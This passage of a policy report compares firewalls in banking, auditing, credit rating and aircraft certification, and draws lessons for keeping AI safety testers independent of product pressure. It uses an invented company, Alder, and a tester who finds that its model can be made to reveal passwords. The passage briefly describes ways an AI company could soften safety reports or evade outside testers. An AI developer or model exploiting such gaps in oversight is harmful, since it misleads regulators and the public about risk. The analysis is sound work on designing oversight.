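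Spare profit also mattered, but the companies didn't run out of it. Google planned to spend $205 billion in 2026, according to Arjun Kharpal of CNBC, quoted in The Week. The change was in the demand for chips. In 2015, a scientist who spent a year on Go used chips that Google's product teams had little need for. Once every large model required all the chips a company could get, giving researchers the same freedom meant launching products later.

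Competition best fits the timing of these reorganisations. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, Meta had created its product group for generative AI and Google had merged its labs. Langford and his colleagues organised AI Frontiers in the same year, for the same reason. Aghion and colleagues' model implies that research should move under a firm's control once it becomes valuable, as language models had, which could justify moving the work that was close to a product but not the rest. Google came nearest to this division, since Hassabis kept a role in long-term science. Microsoft moved Langford's basic research along with the work on agents, and Meta cut jobs at FAIR itself.

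None of the three labs is known to have had a binding rule that protected its budget or choice of projects. When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google, they were promised an ethics board, but Google never disclosed its members. The board would have judged how Google used AI, not whether scientists could spend five years on proteins. Langford describes the basic deal at Microsoft Research as "do good work and good things happen". He believes that his lab did good work and that Microsoft moved it without its consent.

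Even published commitments have proved easy to withdraw. In 2018, after staff protests, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the pledge in February 2025 and signed an agreement in April 2026 that lets the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nolan reports that Alex Turner, a safety researcher at DeepMind, resigned over that agreement after months of arguing internally against Google's defence work.

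A binding rule would also have had drawbacks. If Google had signed a contract in 2014 to keep DeepMind separate for 20 years, it could not have merged its labs when ChatGPT appeared, and it might never have produced Gemini 3. A narrower commitment, such as a fixed share of computing power for several years, would have protected some long-term research and still let Google merge the labs.

In May 2026 a group of DeepMind's London staff began a campaign for union recognition, the first at a leading AI lab. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. If the staff win recognition under British law, Google will have to negotiate with them over pay, hours and holidays, but not over what they research.

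## Firewalls between bank analysts and investment bankers

From 2003, a court order kept bankers at the biggest American investment banks out of decisions about stock analysts' pay, budgets and choice of companies to study. The labs at Google, Meta and Microsoft, by contrast, depended largely on their parent companies' goodwill. Analysts also publish ratings that anyone can compare, so economists have been able to measure bias before and after the reform.

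### How banking fees influenced ratings

Investment banks employ analysts who study listed companies and advise investors whether to buy, hold or sell the shares. The same banks earn fees from those companies by selling their new shares and bonds and by advising them on mergers. A company that receives a "sell" rating may take its next share issue to another bank, so the bank has a reason to want favourable ratings even though its analysts owe investors an honest opinion.

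In December 1999 Henry Blodget, Merrill Lynch's internet analyst, set a price target of $300 for shares in CMGI, which were trading at $120 to $160. CMGI was rapidly buying other internet companies, which made it a regular source of banking fees. In an internal email Blodget wrote that the price was going "all the way to 5", and by June 2002 it was below a dollar, according to IR Impact's *Behind enemy lines* (2002). In other emails, Merrill's analysts called some of the bank's clients "dogs" or "disasters".

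The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, accused ten firms of letting bankers improperly influence analysts from about mid-1999 to mid-2001. It alleged that three of them, Credit Suisse First Boston, Merrill Lynch and Salomon Smith Barney, had published fraudulent research. The firms neither admitted nor denied the charges.

It isn't clear that aggressive analyst recommendations won banks much business. *Competing for Securities Underwriting Mandates* (Ljungqvist, Marston and Wilhelm, 2003) examined 16,625 American share and bond offerings between December 1993 and June 2002. After allowing for a company's existing ties to each bank, the paper found no evidence that such recommendations helped a bank win the work. But a banker who believed they helped would still have pressed analysts for them.

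Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found that conflicts with investment banking made analysts more optimistic, especially during the late-1990s bubble. But share prices and trading volumes suggested that investors recognised the conflicts and discounted the advice. Investors can do this when several analysts rate the same company.

### What the banks agreed to

In October 2003 Judge William Pauley approved the Global Research Analyst Settlement, which covered the ten firms and two individual analysts. Two more firms, Deutsche Bank and Thomas Weisel Partners, settled on similar terms in 2004. The original defendants' penalties and surrendered profits came to $894 million, according to the SEC's *Federal Court Approves Global Research Analyst Settlement*. The firms also had to spend $432.5 million on independent research and $80 million on investor education, bringing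 the total to about $1.4 billion. Blodget paid $4 million and Jack Grubman, Salomon's telecoms analyst, $15 million. Regulators barred both from the industry for life.

The 2004 version of the SEC's *Addendum A* required research and investment banking to have entirely separate reporting lines and to work in physically separate places. The two heads could still report to the same executive, provided that executive had no direct responsibility for investment banking. Research also got its own legal and compliance staff.

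Senior managers outside investment banking set the research budget. They could consider how the whole firm was doing, but not what investment banking had earned. Each year the audit committee of the parent company's board, or a similarly independent group, checked that they had followed this rule.

The clauses on pay were the most detailed. Bankers could not evaluate analysts or help decide their pay, and the bank could not base that pay on banking revenue, even indirectly. A significant part of a lead analyst's pay had to depend on measurable quality and accuracy, such as how their forecasts compared with those of analysts at other firms. Managers wrote down the criteria in advance and documented each decision. The bank could still link pay to the results of the whole firm and consult its sales staff about the quality of an analyst's work.

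Bankers also lost their say over which individual companies the analysts covered, though they could still have a say in decisions about whole categories, such as covering every company whose shares the bank had sold. A bank that stopped covering a company normally had to publish a final report explaining why, so it couldn't quietly drop an embarrassing rating.

The settlement prohibited analysts and bankers from discussing their work with each other unless an exception applied. A banker who wanted an analyst's view of a proposed deal had to ask through research managers or with a lawyer or compliance officer present, an arrangement known as chaperoning. Analysts could not help pitch for banking business or join the roadshows where companies promote their share issues. They could still advise the committee that decided whether the bank should take on a deal. Bankers working on the deal could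 attend, but the analyst also had to get a chance to speak to the committee without them.

Other clauses helped outsiders check the results. An oversight committee without bankers reviewed changes to ratings. Each bank published every analyst's ratings, price targets and earnings forecasts quarterly, and printed a warning about the conflict of interest on the first page of every research report. Staff had to report any attempt to influence research for the sake of banking business. An independent monitor inspected each bank about eighteen months after the judgment. The bank paid the monitor but could not dismiss them without the SEC's consent or hire them for three years afterwards.

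Finally, each bank had to buy research from at least three independent firms for five years and offer it free to its customers. An independent consultant chose what to buy. For the original ten banks, the $432.5 million averages $8.65 million per bank per year. Many customers received the independent ratings alongside the bank's own on their account statements, so an unusually flattering rating was easier to notice.

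### Whether the bias fell

Ratings became less optimistic, but the change began before the settlement. Barber, Lehavy and colleagues (2006) analysed 438,000 recommendations by 463 banks and brokers on more than 12,000 companies, according to the University of Michigan's *Stock buy recommendations from brokers who seldom give such advice fare better*. They found that the share of "buy" ratings had been falling since mid-2000, soon after the dot-com boom ended. A simple comparison of ratings before and after 2003 would therefore attribute some of the crash's effects to the settlement.

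New industry-wide rules in 2002 and 2003 also restricted many of the same practices at all brokers, including the settlement banks. Madureira (2004), in *Conflicts of Interest, Regulations, and Stock Recommendations*, found that the ten original settlement firms lowered their ratings most aggressively. This suggests that the settlement had an effect beyond that of the rules, though these firms may also have had the most inflated ratings to correct.

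The most informative comparison is between banks covered by the settlement and banks covered only by the industry rules. *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) covers both groups from 1998 to 2009. For each recommendation, it measures the difference between the analyst's rating and the median rating from all analysts covering the same stock. An analyst who says "buy" when the median is "hold" is one step more optimistic than the median. The paper then tests whether this gap was larger for "affiliated" analysts, whose own bank had sold the company's shares or bonds or advised it on a merger.

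Before the settlement, affiliated analysts were too optimistic at both the 12 settlement banks and the other banks. Afterwards, the bias at the settlement banks fell by as much as 81%, according to Larocque (2017), and by 2009 it had disappeared. At the other banks it stayed strong, with affiliated analysts giving more positive ratings and fewer negative ones than unaffiliated analysts. Both groups had gone through the same crash and had to follow the same industry rules, so neither the crash nor the rules can easily explain why only the settlement banks improved.

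At the settlement banks, the remaining bias came from analysts hired before the settlement, and newly hired analysts showed none. At the other banks, new analysts were as likely as existing ones to favour their employer's clients. Larocque suggests that the settlement banks had changed their culture, hiring or training. Hiring people who had never worked under the old system appears to have been easier than changing the habits of those who had.

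The two groups were not equivalent, however, because regulators had singled out the settlement banks, and investors and journalists probably watched those banks more closely afterwards. The study therefore measures the effect of the whole episode, including the investigation, publicity and fines as well as the firewall.

In *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009) judged the reforms as a whole more favourably. They found that affiliated analysts were no longer more likely than others to issue optimistic ratings, though they remained reluctant to issue pessimistic ones. The studies may disagree because they define a banking relationship differently. Earlier studies had looked mainly at share issues, whereas Corwin and his co-authors included bonds and mergers. Analysts could have stopped favouring one kind of client while still favouring another.

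*Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias* (2017) compared analysts in the United States and other countries whose banks were involved in mergers. Over the 180 days around a merger announcement, these affiliated analysts' optimism fell significantly more in the United States than elsewhere, but the results for the 90 days before the announcement were mixed.

Some of the pressure also shifted to analysts' future job prospects, which the firewall's rules on current pay did little to address. Serafeim and Wu (2017) studied analysts who cover banks and may one day want a job at one of them. These analysts began the year with relatively optimistic earnings forecasts for a possible future employer and ended it with relatively pessimistic ones, which are easier for the bank to beat. They did not do this for banks that were unlikely to hire them. The pattern became stronger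 after the settlement, and the more biased analysts were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank.

After the settlement, analysts also began to use "top picks" to draw attention to the stocks they liked most. Institutional Investor's *After Regulators Cracked Down Wall Street Banks Cleaned Up Their Research* describes a study of 3,563 of these picks by 113 firms between 1999 and 2016. The picks were more likely to be investment banking clients, which looks like the old favouritism, but they were also worth more to investors than ordinary "buy" recommendations. Analysts may know clients better than other companies, so they can favour clients and still give useful advice.

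### What research lost

Ratings can become less biased and still give investors less information. Economists measure the information in a rating by how far the share price moves when the analyst publishes it. Kadan and colleagues found that ratings were less informative overall than before. Optimistic ratings became rarer and more informative, while neutral and pessimistic ones became more common and less informative. Many firms had also replaced five rating categories with three, so their analysts could no longer distinguish a "strong buy" from a "buy".

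Results from Barber and his co-authors help to explain this. Upgrades to "buy" were a better guide when they came from brokers who rarely gave that rating. Downgrades were a better guide when they came from brokers who usually said "buy", by an average of 0.46 percentage points a month. A rating is most useful when it departs from the broker's habit, so "hold" and "sell" became somewhat less useful as they became routine.

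*The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures And Their Impact* found that an exceptionally large number of "all-star" analysts, whom *Institutional Investor* magazine had ranked as leaders in their industries, left the profession after the banks changed how they paid analysts. Some may have been stars partly because they brought in banking business, while others took real expertise with them, and the number of departures doesn't show how many analysts were in each group.

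The settlement also cut off the banking fees that had helped pay for research. IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014) argues that the settlement destroyed the business model that supported much of the industry. Independent research firms grew to fill the gap, but so did research paid for by the companies it covered, which has the same conflict of interest as an auditor or credit-rating agency paid by its client.

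Critics of the settlement mostly point to lost research coverage. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, said in *Statement On The Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2025) that Wall Street had produced far less research since 2004, particularly on small and medium-sized companies. He called this no coincidence but did not estimate how much of the decline the settlement caused. He also blamed European and British rules on how fund managers pay for research. Robert Cook, who runs the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the American brokerage industry's own regulator, attributes the decline to several causes.

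The evidence for lower bias is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the settlement reduced coverage. The loss of information in the ratings is also well documented, but Kadan and colleagues studied the settlement together with the industry rules, so the firewall may not have caused it.

### How the settlement ended

Under the original settlement, the parties expected the SEC to agree to change any clause still in force on 1 October 2008, unless the change would harm the public interest. In 2009 the banks told the court that every remaining clause should be removed. The SEC disagreed, so the banks narrowed their request.

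In March 2010 Judge Pauley removed the clauses of the Global Research Analyst Settlement that barred bankers from influencing analysts' pay and barred analysts from pitching for business, because industry rules by then offered comparable protection. The settlement still required a separate budget, physical separation, oversight committees and chaperones, according to the SEC's *Court Approves Modifications to Global Research Analyst Settlement* (2010). The banks also wanted bankers to be allowed to ask analysts about market trends without a chaperone. Pauley refused, calling this "contrary to the public interest" in the Southern District of New York's *S.E.C v. Bear, Stearns & Co* (2010).

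FINRA introduced a broader industry rule, Rule 2241, in 2015. Ten years later the banks asked the court to end what was left of the settlement. They argued that the rule dealt with the same conflicts and that a separate regime for a few banks added costs without protecting investors. The banks also complained that a banker could not even ask an analyst for the dial-in details of a public conference call, according to Ropes & Gray's *SEC Agrees to Ease Long-Standing Research Analyst Restrictions on Major Banks* (2025). The SEC (2025) agreed on 5 December 2025 that ending the restrictions was in the public interest. The court has since approved the change, according to Cook's *Time to Move On*.

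The settlement banks now follow Rule 2241, as do more than 250 other firms. Bankers still can't review draft research, supervise analysts or influence their pay, and analysts still can't pitch for banking business. Each firm must also maintain information barriers, but it can decide when conversations between bankers and analysts need a chaperone.

Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected in *The Wall Street Journal* that Wall Street analysts might become corrupt again. He cited a 2014 enforcement case in which an analyst at a firm outside the settlement had improperly pitched for work on a share issue. Cook replied that the settlement had not prevented the misconduct, since analysts at several banks bound by it had broken the same rule in the same case. But in 2010 the court had removed the settlement's own ban on pitching and left the matter to the industry rules, so the case is at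 least as much a failure of those rules as of the settlement.

A better reason to worry is that Corwin and his co-authors judged the industry rules of the early 2000s largely ineffective at big banks outside the settlement. Rule 2241, which appeared six years after their data end, is stricter in some respects and may work better. The settlement banks may also have changed their habits permanently, since the last traces of bias had gone by 2009. Their ratings from 2026 onwards will test both possibilities.

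### How economists detect a leak

Rules on analysts mainly limit bankers' influence over them. Banks also use information barriers to keep confidential information about borrowers from people who trade shares. A company that wants a loan may show its lender unpublished forecasts, or admit that it is about to miss a payment. A trader who knew this could buy or sell before the news became public. Because these conversations are private, outsiders can only look for leaks indirectly, through trades that would be hard to explain without one.

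*Information Flows Within Financial Conglomerates* (Massa and Rehman, 2008) examines how mutual funds changed their holdings of companies that had borrowed from a bank in the same group as the fund. The funds traded around the time of the loans in ways that improved their returns, and the effect was stronger when the fund and the bank were geographically close. This points to personal contact between employees more than to an official policy of sharing information.

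A fund might still have made good choices because it understood the borrower's industry. Ivashina and Sun (2011), in *Institutional Stock Trading on Loan Market Information*, linked trades more closely to the time when investors received confidential information. They studied institutional investors, such as fund managers, that had helped to finance corporate loans. Lenders receive confidential information when a borrower renegotiates a loan. The study used public filings to find these renegotiations, then compared later trades in the borrower's shares by managers who had taken part in the renegotiation with trades by managers who had not. The participants earned several percentage points a year more.

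*Know Your Customer*, a study of German banks by Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, used more detailed data. It matched supervisors' records of individual trades with a national register of loans to compare a company's main lenders with other banks trading the same shares. In the two weeks before good news, the lenders built up positions that would gain if the price rose. Before bad news, they did the opposite. They closed the positions soon after the announcement.

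Haselmann and his co-authors found that banks repeatedly made well-timed trades in the shares of companies they lent to, including before unscheduled events. If a carmaker's main lender is the only bank to buy heavily before a surprise takeover bid, it may have been lucky, but luck is an unlikely explanation for a pattern across many borrowers. Expertise is a better explanation, but it would not tell a bank when an unscheduled announcement was coming. The study also found that knowledge of particular industries or companies could not account for the pattern.

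None of these studies provides direct evidence of anyone passing on confidential information, and each relies on ruling out other explanations. Together they still make it hard to believe that information barriers reliably prevent leaks, even where trading on inside information is a crime.

An AI company would be harder to check from outside than a bank. A product manager who learns early that a test has gone badly could lobby for a softer report or move the launch forward, and neither would appear in market data. But if the company logged who opened each draft and saved every version, an inspector could see whether conclusions tended to soften soon after product managers read them.

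### Which features worked, and what an AI company could copy

The settlement introduced its clauses together, so no study can measure the effect of each one separately, but comparing banks narrows the possibilities. At other large banks, industry rules also kept bankers out of decisions on analysts' pay and banned analysts from pitching. The bias there persisted, so those two bans were not enough on the terms then in force. The settlement banks had also gone through an investigation, paid large fines and accepted monitors, chaperones and protected budgets.

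Corwin and his co-authors give most of the credit to the harsher consequences expected for publishing biased research. Later evidence supports them. *Changes in Analysts' Stock Recommendations Following Regulatory Action Against Their Brokerage* (Call, Sharp and Wong, 2019) found that analysts became less biased after regulators acted against their firm, and that bias also fell at firms regulators had not punished. A firewall probably works better when the people on both sides have seen someone punished for breaching it.

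| Feature | Evidence from banks | Counterpart in an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation and fines | Strongest, though mixed with the other reforms | A regulator that can detect and punish a misleading safety report |
| Pay independent of banking revenue | Not enough alone | Flat pay for testers and no company shares |
| Protected research budget | No separate test | Money and computing power set without the product division |
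| Chaperoned contact | No separate test | A record or witness when product staff discuss unfinished findings |
| Published ratings | Made bias measurable | Published test results and forecasts |
| Independent research for customers | No separate test | A second assessment from testers the company did not choose |

Several of these features would be weaker in an AI company. The settlement let banks link analysts' pay to the results of the whole firm. At a large bank with many businesses, one share issue makes little difference to those results. An AI company may earn most of its money from a few models, so a bonus based on its overall results would reward a tester for approving the next one. The rule on reporting lines also let research and banking share a boss who did not run banking, but the chief executive of an AI company is often closely involved in product launches.

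Rewarding safety testers for accuracy would be difficult too. An analyst's earnings forecast can be checked within months, but a safety tester's warning may lead engineers to fix the flaw, and then nobody can observe the harm the flaw would have caused.

Who chaperones work for also matters. According to former Meta researchers, lawyers limited what the company's scientists could study and write. A lawyer who reports to the product side, or whose main task is to reduce the risk of lawsuits, could make a meeting more intimidating for a researcher. The settlement partly dealt with this by giving research its own legal and compliance staff, though they could still belong to the bank's wider legal department.

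The clause on deal committees would be easier to copy. At Alder, the invented AI company, Noor would have the right to tell the launch committee about the password flaw without the head of product in the room. The committee could still approve the launch, but it would hear the finding from the person who made it. This would require very little of Alder, and Noor could still work with the engineers every day.

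Before each launch, Alder could also publish its testers' estimate of how often attackers would get the model to reveal a password, and later report the actual rate. If several companies did this, economists could compare testers who held company shares with testers who did not, much as Corwin and his co-authors compared analysts. They would have to rely on the companies to count failures honestly, because there is no independent record of failures like a stock exchange's record of share prices.

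## Auditors and rating agencies: separation when the client still pays

Auditors and credit-rating agencies have different owners from the companies they judge, which puts them at the far end of the scale of separation. But the company being judged usually pays the fee and can hire someone else next time. This payer problem tests the argument's third premise, that a barrier holds even while the party being judged funds the judge.

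### The Gujarat experiment

The strongest evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year field experiment run with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, highly polluting plants had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

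The formal rules were strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But each plant chose its auditor and agreed the fee. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were therefore presumably not taking all the required samples.

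The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers put a random half of them under new rules and randomly assigned each of these an auditor, whom the plant had to accept. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, made unannounced visits to repeat a fifth of the readings. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000. Near the end, the colleges also rechecked some plants that were still under the old rules, so that the researchers could compare the two systems.

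Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while rechecks put the figure at 59%. Auditors reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the rechecks found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new rules cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

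Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reduction, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and her co-authors trace this to the regulator's penalties, since accurate reports reduced pollution where plants expected the regulator to act on them. The regulator seldom threatened to close a plant that was slightly over the limit, but when a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, it issued a closure warning or cut off utilities over 70% of the time.

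The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts needed each other. If plants had still chosen their auditors, those known for leniency would have kept winning business, however often someone rechecked their readings. Without rechecks, auditors could have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. The accuracy bonus started a year after the rest, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution had been falling at the plants under the new rules, but it jumped when the bonus began. That suggests the bonus made auditors more honest, although the researchers had not randomised its timing.

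The new rules did more than attract better auditors. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants that had not chosen them than at those that had.

### Taking away the choice of auditor

Gujarat made random assignment of auditors and double-checking compulsory across the state in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*. Plants still pay a fixed amount for their audits, but they can't choose a more lenient auditor. India's national audit rules of 2025 also require random assignment, according to TaxTMI, a legal information site. But Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules do not mention conflicts of interest arising from payment.

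A reform in Italy comes closer to isolating the effect of letting clients choose their auditors. Mayors used to choose their municipality's auditors for three-year terms, which they could renew. A 2011 law replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each municipality when the sitting auditor's term ended, between late 2012 and 2015. The law did not change the rules on auditors' pay.

Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared municipalities that had received a randomly drawn auditor with those still waiting for one. The share of auditors who got a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Municipalities' net surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, mainly because they collected over 20% more property tax.

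*Auditors' Conflict of Interest* (Barone, Conti and colleagues, 2020) studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell and more municipalities showed official signs of financial distress. It concluded that the new auditors were exposing problems that the old ones had hidden. In central and southern Italy, the accounts also showed fewer statistical signs of invented figures.

The two papers measure surpluses differently and use different comparison groups, which may explain why their results conflict. But both present their results as signs of greater independence, so better and worse finances both count in favour of the reform. Vannutelli also has a more specific and more useful finding, that the effects were larger where the outgoing auditor was in a first term and could still hope to be reappointed by the mayor. This suggests that the prospect of being rehired had made auditors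 lenient, and the random draw removed that prospect without changing who paid.

Evidence from South Korea, where regulators have chosen auditors for certain companies, is mixed. *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?* (2009) found that managers did less to inflate reported profits when the regulator picked the auditor. Bae, Choi and Kallapur (2021), in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found no improvement in measures including audit hours and the auditors' formal opinions. The companies that regulators singled out may have differed from others in ways that affected their accounts. Under a broader system introduced in 2019, companies choose their own auditor for six years and the regulator chooses for the next three. Kim and Kim link this system to better financial reporting.

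Company accounts are also harder to recheck than chimney emissions, which a second inspector can measure again ten days later. Two honest accountants may disagree about what a doubtful loan is worth. Randomly assigning auditors removes their reason to please the client, but penalising careless work still requires a recheck.

### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a bond's issuer, the borrower, is to repay it. The issuer usually pays for the rating and wants a high one because that makes borrowing cheaper. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act ordered the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to limit commercial influence on ratings (Courthouse News, *SEC Wants Chinese Wall at Credit Rating Agencies*). The SEC adopted its rules in 2014. An agency may not issue a rating if its sales or marketing staff try to influence it (Appel, 2022, *S&P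 Global fined $2.5M over conflict of interest lapses*).

A case against S&P, one of the largest agencies, shows how such a barrier can fail. In 2017 an issuer asked S&P to rate a security backed by large home loans. S&P had not rated any of this client's deals since 2015 (SEC Actions, *Conflicts Draws Sanctions for Rating Agency*), so its sales staff had a client to win back. S&P first told the client that the deal met a minimum requirement for AAA, the top rating, but later contacted it again about the assessment. The SEC (2022) found that sales staff repeatedly pressed the analysts over the rating during five days in August 2017.

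S&P already required its compliance department to review messages between sales staff and ratings analysts, much as banks chaperoned their analysts. The SEC nevertheless concluded that the sales staff had become participants in the rating, because of what they wrote and how many urgent messages they sent in a short time, according to InvestmentNews' *S&P to pay $2.5 million to settle SEC conflict-of-interest charges* (2022). The SEC imposed the penalty five years after the messages were sent.

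In the same year the SEC charged a smaller agency, Egan-Jones, and its founder, Sean Egan. The SEC's order found that in 2019 Egan had dealt with a client's business while heading the group that set ratings, and no barrier between two departments can work when one person does both jobs.

Even a perfect barrier of this kind would leave the issuer paying. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) examines what happened when S&P switched from charging investors to charging issuers in 1974. Moody's had switched four years earlier, so its rating of the same bond serves as a benchmark. While S&P charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. After it started charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

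S&P raised its ratings only for bonds with higher expected fees or weaker credit quality, where the temptation to please the issuer was greatest. If S&P had become more optimistic about bonds in general, its other ratings should have risen too. The study does not show that the higher ratings were less accurate. An issuer that pays for a rating can usually also choose the agency, so the switch to issuer payment may have changed who chose the agency as well as who paid.

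Duflo and colleagues cite two other studies with similar findings. One compared an agency that charged issuers with one that charged investors, and found a wider gap between their ratings when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. The other examined one agency's ratings of complex debt securities. The team that monitored existing ratings made more accurate judgements than the more business-oriented team that issued them, and the difference between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

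Charging investors also creates a conflict of interest, because some investors want high ratings too. Regulators often require financial firms to hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so a generous rating lets a firm buy a riskier bond with a higher yield without holding the extra capital. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, which charged investors, tended to upgrade higher-yielding bonds.

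The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that having issuers pay for ratings gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives. It points out that lower-rated securities defaulted more often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. This shows that the agencies ranked the securities in roughly the right order, but they could still have rated all of them too highly.

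### Accounting firms

Large accounting firms also sell consulting and tax advice, which gives them a second reason to please the companies they audit. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 restricted the other services an American auditor could sell to a company it audited. It also created a non-profit body to decide who may audit public companies and to investigate and fine auditors. The act gave the job of hiring the auditor to a committee of the company's board instead of its managers, which moved the choice further from the people who prepare the accounts but kept it inside the company. Three former SEC chairmen recommended making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

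Britain separated audit from other work more thoroughly. *What is Operational Separation?* (2026), by the British audit policy group CPIA, describes how. In 2019 the competition authority proposed that the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) separate the two internally. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors, published principles for the separation in 2020. The firms adopted them voluntarily and finished implementing them in late 2024.

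Each firm's audit practice now has its own accounts and a board with an independent majority. At least 75% of the practice's revenue must come from audit and closely related work. Audit partners get no reward for selling other services. The practice pays a market price when it borrows a tax or valuation specialist from elsewhere in the firm. Firms told CPIA that the hardest part was deciding which specialists belonged inside the audit practice and what to charge for the others.

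Tax Research UK's *The Financial Reporting Council refuses to bite the bullet* (2020) objected that separating the work without splitting the firms made "no sense at all". The government had planned to give a new regulator a reserve power to order a full split, but dropped the plan with the rest of its audit bill in January 2026.

According to CPIA (2026), the FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality* (2026) reported positive results for at least 89% of inspected audits at each of the four largest firms, for the second year running. CPIA describes quality as stable and no longer rising. It is unclear what operational separation contributed, because over the same period the FRC changed how it supervises firms and punishes failures, and the firms invested heavily and adopted new quality standards. The Accountant's *FRC's latest audit quality review suggests consolidation, says CPIA* also attributes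 the improvement to several of these changes together.

Firms and the independent members of their audit boards told CPIA that separation had improved the culture of audit practices. They have an interest in saying so, but some board members also cautioned against overstating their own influence, since executives still run the practices. Separate accounts show that some audit practices are doing better financially than the rest of their firms. Audit can evidently pay for itself, which weakens the argument that auditors need consulting profits to survive.

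EY tried to go further than the regulator asked. In 2022 its global leaders backed Project Everest, a plan to turn most of its consulting business into a separate listed company. The consultants would have been free to sell to companies that EY audited. EY dropped the plan in April 2023 after the leaders of its American firm refused to go ahead. One of the main disputes was over tax specialists, whom the auditors needed and the consulting business also wanted. Even if the split had succeeded, companies would still have chosen and paid their own auditors.

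### Who chooses, who pays and who checks

The table leaves out reporting lines, where the British audit reform and the American rating rules made their main changes.

| System | Who chooses the auditor or agency | Who pays | Who checks the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat before the experiment | The plant | The plant, at a negotiated price | The regulator, mostly as a formality |
| Gujarat experiment | A random draw | A central fund, at a fixed rate | Engineering colleges, for a fifth of readings |
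| Italian municipalities since the reform | A random draw | The municipality, within national limits | The national audit court reviews reports |
| British company audits | The company | The company | The FRC inspects a sample |
| American credit ratings | Usually the issuer | Usually the issuer | The SEC polices conflicts of interest |

New reporting lines can stop a consultant or salesperson from pressuring a colleague, but the client can still take its business elsewhere, and fear of that can make an auditor lenient without anyone asking. The Italian evidence suggests that the client's power to rehire its auditor matters even when the pay rules stay the same. A client's money probably does less harm when the client can't set the amount, withhold it or decide who gets it.

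For organisations that test AI models, the equivalent questions are who selects them, who pays them and who may publish the results. Alder, the invented AI company, can replace an outside tester it finds too strict. To remove that threat, Alder could pay a fixed fee into a common fund, which a regulator would use to pay a qualified tester chosen at random and a second one to repeat some of the tests. Even a tester that refuses Alder's money needs access to the model, which Alder can withhold next time. The same problem applies to any outside evaluator, including METR. Gujarat's auditors also sent their reports directly to the regulator. If a tester needs Alder's consent to publish, people outside the company may never hear about a flaw it finds. Random selection would be harder in AI if only a few organisations can do the tests, and each might need months to learn how a company's systems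 work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments lasting longer than a year for financial auditors, who face a similar problem.

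## Independent safety authority inside Boeing and NASA

An inspector who works for the manufacturer sees the product every day, and so avoids the problems outside testers have in getting access and learning how the system works. The fourth premise of the argument for separation is that a separate unit inside the producer can still influence decisions. Boeing and NASA both employed people to check safety independently, and both had fatal accidents after managers set aside concerns from their own staff. The US Navy gives its submarine safety staff more power and has a much better safety record.

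### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, approves new aircraft designs and certifies each finished aircraft. It lacks the staff to do all this work itself, and the law has allowed some of it to be delegated since the 1920s. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) programme, a manufacturer runs a unit of its own employees who inspect parts, witness tests and approve designs on the FAA's behalf.

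Boeing has had such a unit since 2009. It had more than 1,000 members when an expert panel examined it for the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (February 2024). While doing this work, the members are legally distinct from Boeing and must act independently of it, but Boeing pays them, so the payer problem exists here within a single company.

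Unlike an adviser, a unit member can refuse to approve a design. On the 737 MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, according to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. About 45 FAA employees oversaw roughly 1,500 Boeing representatives.

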